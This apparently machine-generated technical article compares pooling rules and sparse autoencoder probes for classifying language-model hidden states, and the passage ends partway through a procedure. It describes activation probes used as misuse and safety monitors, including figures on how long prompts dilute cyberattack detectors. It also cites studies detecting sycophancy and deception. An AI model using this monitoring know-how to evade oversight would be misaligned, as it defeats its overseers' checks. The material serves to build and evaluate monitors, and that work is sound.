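# Comparing pooled, single-token and sparse autoencoder probes on transformer hidden states

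## Hidden states, probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether an email is spam or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Probes add little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind put probes into production to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

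Most probes work on raw activations. A newer kind works on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active units, many of which seem to match recognisable concepts. Researchers disagree about whether these units are a better input, and much of the disagreement is about how each probe handles a text with many tokens. An apparent lead for SAE units shrank once the probe on raw activations could also learn how to combine tokens.

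### One label for a whole matrix

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of d numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation at that layer, where d is usually in the thousands. The hidden states of a text of T tokens at one layer form a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and d columns.

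Each text has a single label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else, and nothing marks which tokens made it spam. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) collects 113 binary classification datasets whose texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. If d is 4,000, the hidden states of the longest texts contain about four million numbers per text at one layer, with only one binary label to train on.

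The usual choice is a last-token probe, which reads only the hidden state of the final token. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, that hidden state can contain information from all the earlier text, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues used last-token probes for their main experiments. But the probe can miss information that the model represented clearly much earlier in the text and did not carry forward to the final token. The alternative is pooling, which is any rule that turns the values at all tokens into one vector or score.

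### The probe itself

Suppose the text has already come down to a single vector x. The standard probe is then logistic regression, which has one weight for each entry of x plus a constant b, and outputs

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The product w·x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps that total to a value p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is 1. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts only w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a text with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text with label 0. A text with label 1 has a loss of 0.69 if p = 0.5 and 4.6 if p = 0.01, so a confident mistake adds much more to the total loss than an uncertain prediction.

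A probe of this kind on raw hidden states is called a dense probe, and it is prone to overfitting. With 4,000 weights and 100 labelled texts, some w will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, because a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. A perfect training score therefore means very little, and we need another criterion to choose among the many weight vectors that achieve it.

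Training adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, with a strength λ. The L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. It pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights and hardly any exact zeros. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. It pushes equally hard however small the weight is, so many weights become exactly zero and the probe relies on the few that remain. Kantamneni and colleagues use L2 for their dense probes and L1 for their SAE probes, as do Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Common software sets the strength through C = 1/λ, so a large C means a weak penalty.

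To score a probe, most of this literature uses the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. Take two spam emails with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary emails with scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a spam email with an ordinary one:

- 0.9 against 0.6: correct order
- 0.9 against 0.2: correct order
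- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: correct order

Ranking three of the four pairs correctly gives an AUC of 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy on the same four emails is 50% with a cut-off of 0.5 but 75% with a cut-off of 0.3. The AUC needs no cut-off, which makes it handy for comparing methods. But it can be high for a probe that is useless as an alarm, where only the very top of the ranking matters. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report the share of positives caught when 1% of negatives raise a false alarm.

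### Sparse autoencoders

One reason to give a probe a different input than the hidden state is that the hidden state's individual numbers are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggested that this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which works because only a few concepts are present at any one time. If that is right, each activation is roughly a constant plus a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

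An SAE is an attempt to learn the list. It has two halves:

encoder: z = f(E(x − b₀) + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b₀

Here x is one token's hidden state, E and D are learned matrices, and b₀ and b₁ are learned constants. The entries of z are the latents. Their number is the SAE's width, W, normally far larger than d. Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and f is a rule that sets most latents to zero. In its common form the training loss is

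‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the hidden state. The second grows with the number or size of the active latents. The SAE trains without labels on activations from ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. One SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9b has a width of 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408, so about 2.5% of its latents fire on a typical token. They also tried one with roughly 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259, or about 0.1%.

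The rule f comes in three main versions:

- In a ReLU SAE, a latent fires whenever its input to f is positive, and an L1 penalty on the latents during training keeps the number of positives down.
- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million latents, keeps a fixed number of the largest inputs on each token and zeroes the rest.
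- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every latent its own learned threshold and passes the input through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold.

Say four latents have inputs 3.0, 0.4, −1.0 and 1.2. ReLU keeps 3.0, 0.4 and 1.2. TopK with room for two keeps 3.0 and 1.2. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 keeps only 3.0. (The K in TopK is a setting of the SAE. It has nothing to do with k, the number of latents that an SAE probe is allowed to use.)

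These differences also affect probing. Gao and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE also shrinks the latents that do fire. Under TopK, a latent can drop to zero on a token because others grew, even if its own input did not change. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) built their probes with a JumpReLU rule with one shared threshold instead of the TopK rule, which let them compute each latent independently of the others.

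### Why latents might help

The idea of using SAE latents as classifier inputs goes back at least to *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024) by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, an Anthropic note presented as informal, preliminary work. Kantamneni and colleagues turned the idea into a hypothesis testable at scale. If latents match concepts, a few of them should be enough to predict the label. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights to fit, compared with thousands for a dense probe, so it should need fewer labelled texts and be less affected by wrong labels.

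A probe on sparse autoencoder latents should also generalise better than a dense probe. Suppose the spam in the training set is longer than the ordinary mail. A dense probe can learn a direction that mixes "spam" with "long", because doing so doesn't hurt its accuracy on the training data. A probe on a latent that responds only to sales pitches would ignore length, so it would still work on new messages where spam is short.

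The hypothesis can't depend on the latents containing extra information, because the encoder computes them from the hidden state. A token's latents contain nothing about the text that its hidden state lacks, and they may well contain less, since the reconstruction is imperfect. Any gain has to come from the form of the input. The latents are a non-linear function of the hidden state, so a linear probe on them can draw boundaries that a linear dense probe can't. SAE training fixes this function beforehand, using unlabelled text. This gives the probe an inductive bias, which helps or hurts depending on whether the label lines up with the latents.

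It is far from settled whether latents match concepts. The training loss rewards only good reconstruction from few active latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no meaningful structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining around 71% of the variance.

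*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two further problems with real latents. In splitting, one concept is spread over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. In both cases a concept can be present while a latent for it is inactive, so a probe that reads only a few latents may miss it. The hypothesis is therefore plausible but needs careful testing.

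### What can differ between two probes

Two probes on the same texts can differ in their representation (hidden states or latents), their pooling rule and their classifier. Tyagi and Heimersheim write a linear dense probe as θᵀAgg(A), where A is the matrix of hidden states, Agg is the pooling rule and θ contains the classifier's weights. They write their SAE probe as θᵀAgg(Zₖ), where Zₖ contains the selected latents at every token. Both formulas use the same Agg, so the two probes pool in the same way.

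Suppose a paper compares a dense last-token probe with an SAE probe that pools over all tokens, and reports AUCs of 0.80 and 0.87. The 0.07 difference could come from the SAE features, the pooling, or both. The table below gives three sets of invented numbers, each consistent with both reported AUCs.

| What is really going on | Dense, last token | Dense, pooled | SAE, last token | SAE, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
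| Pooling does all the work | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Latents do all the work | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Only the combination helps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The two reported numbers fit every row. In symbols, the gain splits as

AUC(SAE, pooled) − AUC(dense, last) = [AUC(SAE, pooled) − AUC(dense, pooled)] + [AUC(dense, pooled) − AUC(dense, last)].

The first bracket is what the latents add when both probes use pooling, and the second is what pooling adds to a dense probe. The paper measured only their sum. More data can't separate them without a run of a pooled dense probe, which the paper did not include.

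People do make this mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE probes that used many tokens beat baselines that used only one.

Probes that use an L1 penalty on sparse autoencoder latents and an L2 penalty on hidden states differ in both representation and penalty, and the difference in penalty is easier to overlook. The pairing is sensible because few latents are expected to matter, while there is no such expectation for raw dimensions. Using the same pooling formula for both doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a rule that suits sparse latents can suit hidden states badly. It is safer to compare the representations using the pooling and penalty that work best for each on validation data.

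### What a fair comparison holds equal

"Best that validation data can find" only means something if both probes had the same resources for finding it.

For a fair comparison, an SAE probe and a dense probe need the same labelled texts in the same split, and the label count has to include any labels used to choose latents or settings. Both probes also need the same tuning policy, because comparing a carefully tuned SAE probe with a dense probe on default settings mostly measures the tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 10 settings for each type of classifier, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed theirs in advance, reasoning that someone with a handful of positive examples can't set any aside for validation. Either policy is defensible if it applies to both probes.

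An SAE probe takes more compute than a dense probe if the SAE's own training is counted. A dense probe needs only activations from the labelled texts, while an SAE probe also needs a trained SAE. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, using over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Somebody who downloads one of these SAEs for free may reasonably ignore the compute used to train it, but somebody who has to train an SAE for a new model can't.

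The same SAEs were also each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, which a dense probe does not benefit from. This matters most when the unlabelled text resembles the task. Tillman and Mossing point out that the SAE in Anthropic's 2024 note had some fine-tuning on data relevant to the classification problem being tested, and they kept such data out of their own SAE. If a probe on an SAE fine-tuned this way beats a dense probe, the extra text may be the reason.

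## Turning many token activations into one score

Among dense probes the representation stays the same, which makes them the place to compare pooling rules first.

The rows of X are x₁, …, x_T, one hidden state per token. Each rule below produces one score s for the whole text, and σ turns s into a probability as before. The formulas omit the constant b, which shifts every text's score by the same amount and so doesn't change the ranking.

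### Last token and mean

The last-token probe computes

s = w·x_T.

A last-token probe detects evidence only if it sits at the end of the text or the model has carried it there. Its result also depends on which token comes last. Chat models wrap each turn in template markers, so "last token" can mean the last word of the text or a marker after it, and the two have different hidden states.

Mean pooling averages the rows:

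s = w·x̄, where x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_T)/T.

For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states and scoring the result is the same as scoring each token and averaging the scores:

w·x̄ = (w·x₁ + … + w·x_T)/T.

So a mean-pooled probe also gives a score for every token with no extra work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses these scores to draw heatmaps of the tokens that raise or lower a conversation's score.

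The equality no longer holds when a non-linear function is applied before averaging. Suppose one token scores 4 and nine score −1. The average score is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 0.38, but averaging the ten separate probabilities gives 0.34. The order also matters for probes that contain a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues apply the network to each token and then average, which is a different probe from one that averages first.

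Mean pooling is good at picking up weak evidence that recurs on many tokens. If each token's score is a small signal plus independent noise, averaging 100 tokens keeps the signal and cuts the noise by a factor of ten. In practice, neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the gain is smaller. Mean pooling is bad at picking up evidence confined to a few tokens, because each token in a sequence of T tokens contributes only 1/T of the score.

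The pooling rule also includes the choice of which tokens to average. Bajwa and Poesio removed template markers before pooling because these were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training text. Including them would have diluted the signal. The span can also matter when the format changes between training and test. If the training texts are free dialogue and the test texts are multiple-choice answers, a mean over the whole reply shifts with the format, and a mean over the last few tokens may shift differently. The span therefore needs to be reported with the AUC.

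### Two kinds of maximum

People use "max pooling" for two different rules. The first scores every token and keeps the highest score:

s = max over t of w·x_t.

The second takes the maximum separately in each of the d dimensions and then scores the resulting vector m:

m_j = max over t of X_tj, and s = w·m.

Unlike with averages, the order of pooling and scoring matters when taking a maximum. Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe direction is w = (1, −1). The tokens score 2 and −2, so the maximum score is 2. But the elementwise maximum of the hidden states is (2, 2), which scores 0. This vector combines the first entry of one token with the second entry of the other, so it matches neither token's hidden state, and the negative weight on its second entry cancels the contribution of the first.

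The elementwise result also depends on the choice of axes. We can rotate and reflect the axes by replacing each token's two coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The same two tokens become (√2, √2) and (√2, −√2), and w becomes (0, √2). Each token keeps its score, but the elementwise maximum is now (√2, √2), which scores 2 instead of 0. This is a problem for raw hidden states, because there is little reason to think that the model's individual dimensions are the right axes. A concept may also show up as a large negative value in some dimension, which a maximum discards. For example, the values −5, 0.1 and 0.2 pool to 0.2.

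SAE latents suit the elementwise maximum much better. In the common SAE designs, a latent is never negative, and it is zero when it does not fire. Its maximum over the text is its strongest activation, which is a sensible measure of whether a concept came up anywhere if the latent matches that concept. The axes are also no longer arbitrary, since they are learned in SAE training. However, the maximum still discards token positions, so a text in which two latents fire on the same token can pool to the same vector as one in which they fire 500 tokens apart.

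The elementwise maximum is an odd default for a dense baseline, but it doesn't always fail on hidden states. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling rules on three tasks about environmental, social and governance content. Last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and elementwise maximum on the other two. The paper's explanation is that taking the maximum strengthens signals that are active in only a few tokens, but also makes the score more sensitive to outliers. With thousands of dimensions and a w trained on the pooled vectors, the probe can find dimensions where the maximum happens to be informative.

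The maximum of token scores does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, and it detects a strong local signal in a text of any length. However, it doesn't record how often the signal occurred, and any token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, then about 10% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens trigger the probe, as do nearly all harmless texts with 100,000 tokens.

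### Softmax weighting and the attention probe

Between the mean and the maximum lie weighted averages. Give each token an attention score a_t and turn these scores into weights with the softmax function:

α_t = exp(a_t) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_T)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The softmax probe that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced uses the token's own score for this purpose, a_t = w·x_t/φ, so that

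s = softmax(Xw/φ)·(Xw).

The temperature φ sets how sharp the weighting is. As φ goes to zero, the rule approaches the maximum of the token scores, and as φ grows, it approaches their mean. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5.

The attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues brought into this literature, has one learned vector q for the weights and another, v, for the values:

s = softmax(Xq)·(Xv).

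Because the last step is linear, the score equals v·(α₁x₁ + … + α_T x_T), so the probe classifies a weighted average of the hidden states. The separate q is useful when the tokens that mark the right place differ from the tokens whose scores carry the answer. It adds d weights, for 2d in total.

Training adjusts q using one label per text, with no labels for individual tokens. If token t has the value score s_t = v·x_t, the gradient of the text's score s with respect to q is the sum over tokens of α_t(s_t − s)x_t. To raise the score of a positive text, training turns q toward tokens whose value score is above s and away from tokens whose value score is below it.

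Several other rules are special cases of the attention probe. With q = 0, all weights are equal and the result is the mean. With q = v/φ, the attention probe becomes the softmax probe. The non-profit research group EleutherAI adds a learned multiple of the token's position to a_t, and a large enough multiple puts all the weight on the last token. EleutherAI also starts q at zero, so training begins with mean pooling and moves away from it only if that fits the labels better. *ReLope* (2026) similarly starts q close to zero in a probe that predicts whether a multimodal model will answer correctly.

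With the best possible q and v, the attention probe is at least as good as the mean and the last token, and a dense baseline with attention is as strong as a dense baseline can be. But training on a few hundred labels may not find those values, so the attention probe may do worse than the simpler methods in practice.

### How attention dilutes

The table varies the length of the earlier text, in which one token scores 4 and all the others score −1. The token scores also serve as the attention scores.

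| Rule | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.50 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | 0.16 | −0.87 | −0.99 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 3.71 | 2.00 | −0.35 |
| Maximum of token scores | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With ten tokens and φ = 1, the strong token has a weight of e⁴ = 54.6 before normalisation, and each of the other nine has a weight of 0.37. The strong token gets 94% of the total weight, and the score is 3.71. With 1,000 tokens, the weights of the 999 weak tokens add up to 367.5, so the strong token gets 13%. Adding weak tokens alone turns the score negative at about 595 tokens in total.

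In general, if the signal token's attention score is higher than that of the T − 1 others by a gap g, its weight is

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−g)).

To keep half of the attention weight among T tokens, a token needs an attention score that is ln(T − 1) higher than the others', assuming the others score equally. This gap is 2.2 for ten tokens, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. An attention probe can learn a larger gap by making its query vector q longer. But if all the training texts are short, a gap of 5 already gives an almost perfect training score, so training doesn't increase it further and the gap is too small for long texts.

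Bounding the attention scores can make this worse. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compute each score as tanh(w·x_t), which lies between −1 and 1, so two tokens' scores can differ by at most 2. A single token can therefore get at most 45% of the weight in a text of ten tokens and 0.7% in a text of 1,000. Such a gate can give one large group of tokens more weight than another, but it can't put most of the weight on one word in a long document.

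The AUC stays high despite dilution if all the texts are equally long and there is little noise. A harmless text whose tokens all score −1 has a pooled score of −1 under every rule in the table, so the 1,000-token text with the signal, which scores −0.35, still ranks above it. Dilution becomes a problem when long texts are ranked against short ones, or when someone sets an alarm threshold on short texts and applies it to long ones.

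Using several heads helps with a different problem. With H heads the probe has H pairs of vectors and adds up the results:

s = Σ over h of softmax(Xq_h)·(Xv_h).

One head can weight the tokens that name a target while another weights the tokens in a request for an exploit, whereas a single head would have to split its weight between the two. But each head's weight on the relevant tokens still gets diluted as the text gets longer.

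### Covariance pooling

All the rules so far treat tokens one at a time and then combine them. Covariance pooling records how dimensions vary together across the tokens of a text:

C = (1/T) Σ over t of (x_t − x̄)(x_t − x̄)ᵀ.

The result is a d × d matrix, and a linear probe on it has one weight for each pair of dimensions. For example, suppose text A has the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and text B has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the mean (0.5, 0.5) and the elementwise maximum (1, 1), so a probe on either one can't separate the texts. The off-diagonal entry of C is 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, because the two dimensions are high on the same token in A and on different tokens in B.

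Covariance pooling also captures variability along a single direction. If the probe's weight matrix is uuᵀ, the score uᵀCu is the variance of the token scores u·x_t within the text. Token scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, −1, 3, −1 have the same mean, but their variances are 0 and 4.

Covariance pooling discards the mean, which has to be appended if it matters. It also discards the sign, since negating every hidden state leaves C unchanged, and the order of the tokens, as averages and maxima do. The bigger problem is the size of C, which has about 8 million distinct entries when d = 4,000, far too many for a few hundred labels. Projecting the hidden states to 64 dimensions first reduces that to 2,080, but a badly chosen projection discards the signal. The comparisons of dense probes below did not test covariance pooling, so the case for it is so far only algebraic.

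### Fitting at one token and scoring all of them

A probe needs a pooling rule twice, once when training finds w and again when w scores a new text. Using different rules for training and scoring can make the probe perform much worse.

Suppose a direction w, fitted on last tokens, gives 2 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones. Commas were not in the training data, and the hidden state at a comma happens to score 3 in any text. Last-token scoring separates the classes perfectly. If we instead score all tokens and take the maximum, every text with a comma gets a 3, whatever its label. The hidden states at commas may well contain the label, but w was not fitted to detect it in them.

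Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token scoring, max pooling and mean pooling on three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They probed for whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true (5,882 answers) and whether a Yelp review is positive (2,000 reviews). Their probe is a closed-form direction, the difference between the two class means adjusted for the spread within each class. For the last-token version, they fitted and scored the direction at the final token. For max pooling, they kept the same direction, scored every token and took the highest score. For mean pooling, they refitted the direction on averaged hidden states and scored the average.

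| Concept | Model | AUC, last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

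After correction for multiple comparisons, all six losses under max pooling are statistically significant, but none of the gains under mean pooling are. However, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, the max column tests a direction fitted at one token position on all the others. They did not fit a direction on all token positions, so the results do not show that a properly trained max probe would lose. They also tried max scoring with directions fitted on averaged hidden states. This never beat the last token, but the fitting and scoring rules differed there too.

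One remedy is to put the maximum inside the training loss, so that the probe is trained on the same score it will be used to compute. The gradient of s with respect to w is then x_t*, where t* is the token that currently has the highest score, so each step adjusts w using one token per text. If a comma has the highest score in a negative text, training lowers that score until another token's is higher. Training this way is slower and noisier than fitting a mean probe, because most tokens contribute nothing to a given step.

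A common shortcut is to copy the text's label onto every token and train an ordinary classifier on the tokens. This trains w on all kinds of tokens, including commas, but it mislabels tokens when only part of the text carries the signal. If one sentence of a long email makes it spam, the tokens in every other sentence are also labeled spam.

### Results on ordinary texts

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two collections of datasets, using activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One collection came from the code of the Gallifant study and includes jailbreak detection, news topics, banking queries and short biographies. The other came from earlier work on finding single neurons for specific features. Mean probes were generally more accurate than last-token probes on the first collection and less accurate on the second.

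An attention probe with eight heads mostly beat the mean probe on the first collection, while results with one head were mixed. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the second collection, the results were noisy. Even one head improved on the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last-token probe, even though EleutherAI's attention probe includes it as a special case. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes do about as well as whichever of the mean and last-token probes suits the dataset. Small differences are weak evidence because EleutherAI published the results as scatter plots without average scores and trained the attention probes with a different optimiser than the simple ones.

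A rule that roughly matches the better of two alternatives is still very useful to someone choosing a dense baseline, because they often can't tell beforehand which alternative will do better.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that the model's response could have serious consequences. They trained on synthetic texts and tested on six other datasets, including real conversations and medical notes. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUC on the development sets, at over 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test sets. The last-token probe did consistently badly. Taking the maximum of the token scores came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues suspect that particular words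 reveal the stakes. Their general explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. They also found that the mean probe was strongest when training data was scarce, which is consistent with it having no q to learn.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated part of this on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim. The table shows their AUCs on test data from a different source or domain than the training data.

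| Probe | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | lower than all last-token and attention probes |
| Attention | 0.755 | second or third |
| Difference of class means, mean | 0.737 | lower than all last-token and attention probes |
| Last token, better of two | 0.687 | 0.879 |

The order reverses between the columns because of how the sycophancy set is written. The assistant's replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in …", and only the final word differs between a sycophantic and an honest reply. Averaging mixes that word with a dozen others that are the same in both replies. The attention probe stayed competitive because it could learn which word differed. In one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word.

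So the reversal reflects the template as much as it reflects sycophancy. The mean might do better on replies that spread flattery over three paragraphs. Bajwa and Poesio also warn that the sycophancy probes may partly detect repetition of the user's words, since they did not separately check how the probes score honest agreement.

In their deception results, however, the performance of last-token pooling depended on how w was fitted. On two test sets combined, logistic regression reached 0.722 with mean pooling and only 0.571 with the last token, but a probe that just takes the difference between the class means reached 0.696 with the last token. A comparison of pooling methods made with one kind of classifier may therefore not hold for another.

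*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all the passages have 300 to 500 tokens. On average across the benchmark, a hierarchical rule based on windows had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The first token had an AUC of 0.502, which is about chance, as expected because it comes before all the content.

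These averages are less informative than they look. Six of the concepts are so easy that nearly any sensible rule exceeds 0.90. Causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality average between 0.39 and 0.41. Agarwal describes these scores as near chance, but 0.39 is too far below chance to come from random guessing on a test of this size. The cause may be that, for these concepts, each negative passage is a rewritten copy of a positive one. If one passage of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe will tend to give the test passage the score of the wrong class.

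The choice of rule matters in the middle group, which includes concepts such as toxicity, frustration and film-review sentiment. There, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The overall ranking varies by model. The last token scored higher than the mean on Llama (0.777 against 0.767) but lower on Mistral (0.751 against 0.768).

Agarwal chose the layer at which mean-pooled hidden states worked best and then tested all the other rules at that layer, as did Bajwa and Poesio. This favors the mean, though the effect is probably small in Agarwal's case because the ranking hardly changed between layers. Choosing a layer separately for each rule would avoid this bias.

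Meyoyan and Del Corro report the largest gains from learned weighting, using a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their probes pool over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers, using fixed pooling (mean or maximum), the tanh gate described above, or full self-attention, which also lets tokens exchange information inside the probe. They compare these methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of positives caught).

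| Method | Trainable weights | F1, ToxicChat | F1, ToxicChat after training on other data | Accuracy, Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 | 69.2 |
| Tanh gate | about 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Self-attention | about 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 87.7 |

ToxicChat is a set of 10,166 real user prompts labeled for toxicity, and Emotion is a set of short messages labeled by emotion. The three methods were much closer on film reviews, with accuracies of 94.1%, 95.1% and 95.2%.

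The 7-point gain from fixed pooling to the gate can't be credited to learned token weights alone, because the gate also learns layer weights and Meyoyan and Del Corro never vary the two separately. Fixed pooling has to average all the layers equally or take a maximum over them, which may hurt it more than the lack of learned token weights. Moving from the gate to self-attention multiplies the number of weights by 350, to 35 million. At that size the probe is a small transformer and can compute things that the language model did not. That may be right for a product, but it gives little evidence about which pooling rule best exposes what the hidden states already contain.

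### Results on very long texts

Dilution was a practical problem for Kramár and colleagues, whose Gemini probes have to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes, and set each probe's alarm threshold, on short prompts. Their long test prompts were close to a million tokens and had a harmful request before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code.

One of their alternatives, MultiMax, replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum: s = Σ over h of max over t of v_h·y_t, where y_t is the output of a small network applied to x_t. The probe they finally selected computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the worked example above, this gives 3.71 for a text of any length, because the strong token is averaged with at most nine others.

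| Probe | Long attacks missed | Alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Moving average of token scores, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and the windowed one missed 9%, so the gap between them on long prompts comes from prompt length, not from the plain probe being weaker in general. The plain probe can also handle long texts if it trains on them, but this takes 22 times as much training compute.

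MultiMax, which uses hard maxima, missed almost nothing but raised an alarm on one in thirteen long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads did so on 82% of them. Each additional head takes another maximum, which gives a stray token another chance to score high. The windowed probe needs evidence from a short run of tokens, which appears to filter out many of these stray tokens.

The table has a second case of fitting with one rule and scoring with another. The probe trained with attention and scored with maxima gave false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the probe trained with maxima. On harmless conversations about cybersecurity, the figures were 70% and 3%. A mismatch is therefore worth checking before use, though it isn't always harmful. The windowed attention probe did about equally well when Kramár and colleagues replaced its windows with plain maxima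 at test time.

### Which rule to try

For a signal that sits in a few tokens, such as a single harmful request in a long document, the first methods to try are the maximum of token scores and attention within windows. The probe should be trained with the chosen method already in place, and its false alarm rate should be checked on harmless texts as long as the longest ones in use. If the training texts are about as long as the test texts, an ordinary attention probe with several heads is a good alternative. A dense probe should be tested with at least one local rule besides the elementwise maximum of raw hidden states.

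The mean is the natural first choice for a signal that runs through the whole text, such as tone, topic or the stakes of a conversation. It has the fewest weights to learn, which matters most when labels are scarce. Attention is worth adding once there are enough labels to train q, though the expected gain is small at best.

When the signal comes at the end, as with a final answer, the last token is the obvious choice. The last content word and the template marker after it are both worth trying, as is an average over the last few tokens. An attention probe with a position term can help when the decisive token is near the end but its exact position varies.

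Researchers often don't know which of these cases applies, and the same concept can fall under different cases in different datasets, as with the sycophancy templates. In that situation, they need to train at least a last-token, a mean-pooled and an attention probe for the dense side of the comparison, plus a max-pooled probe if the texts are long, and choose among them using validation data.

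## Building a probe on sparse autoencoder latents

An SAE probe also needs a pooling rule, as well as an SAE and a way to pick latents. Poor choices produce a weak probe, and it is easy to wrongly blame the latents.

### The four steps

The procedure of Kantamneni and colleagues, extended to texts with many tokens, goes as follows.

1. **Encode.** Run each text through the language model, take the hidden states at one layer and pass each of them through the SAE's encoder. A text of T tokens gives a matrix with T rows and W columns, most of whose entries are zero.
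2. **Pool.** Turn that matrix into one vector with W entries. A last-token probe skips this step and encodes only the final hidden state.
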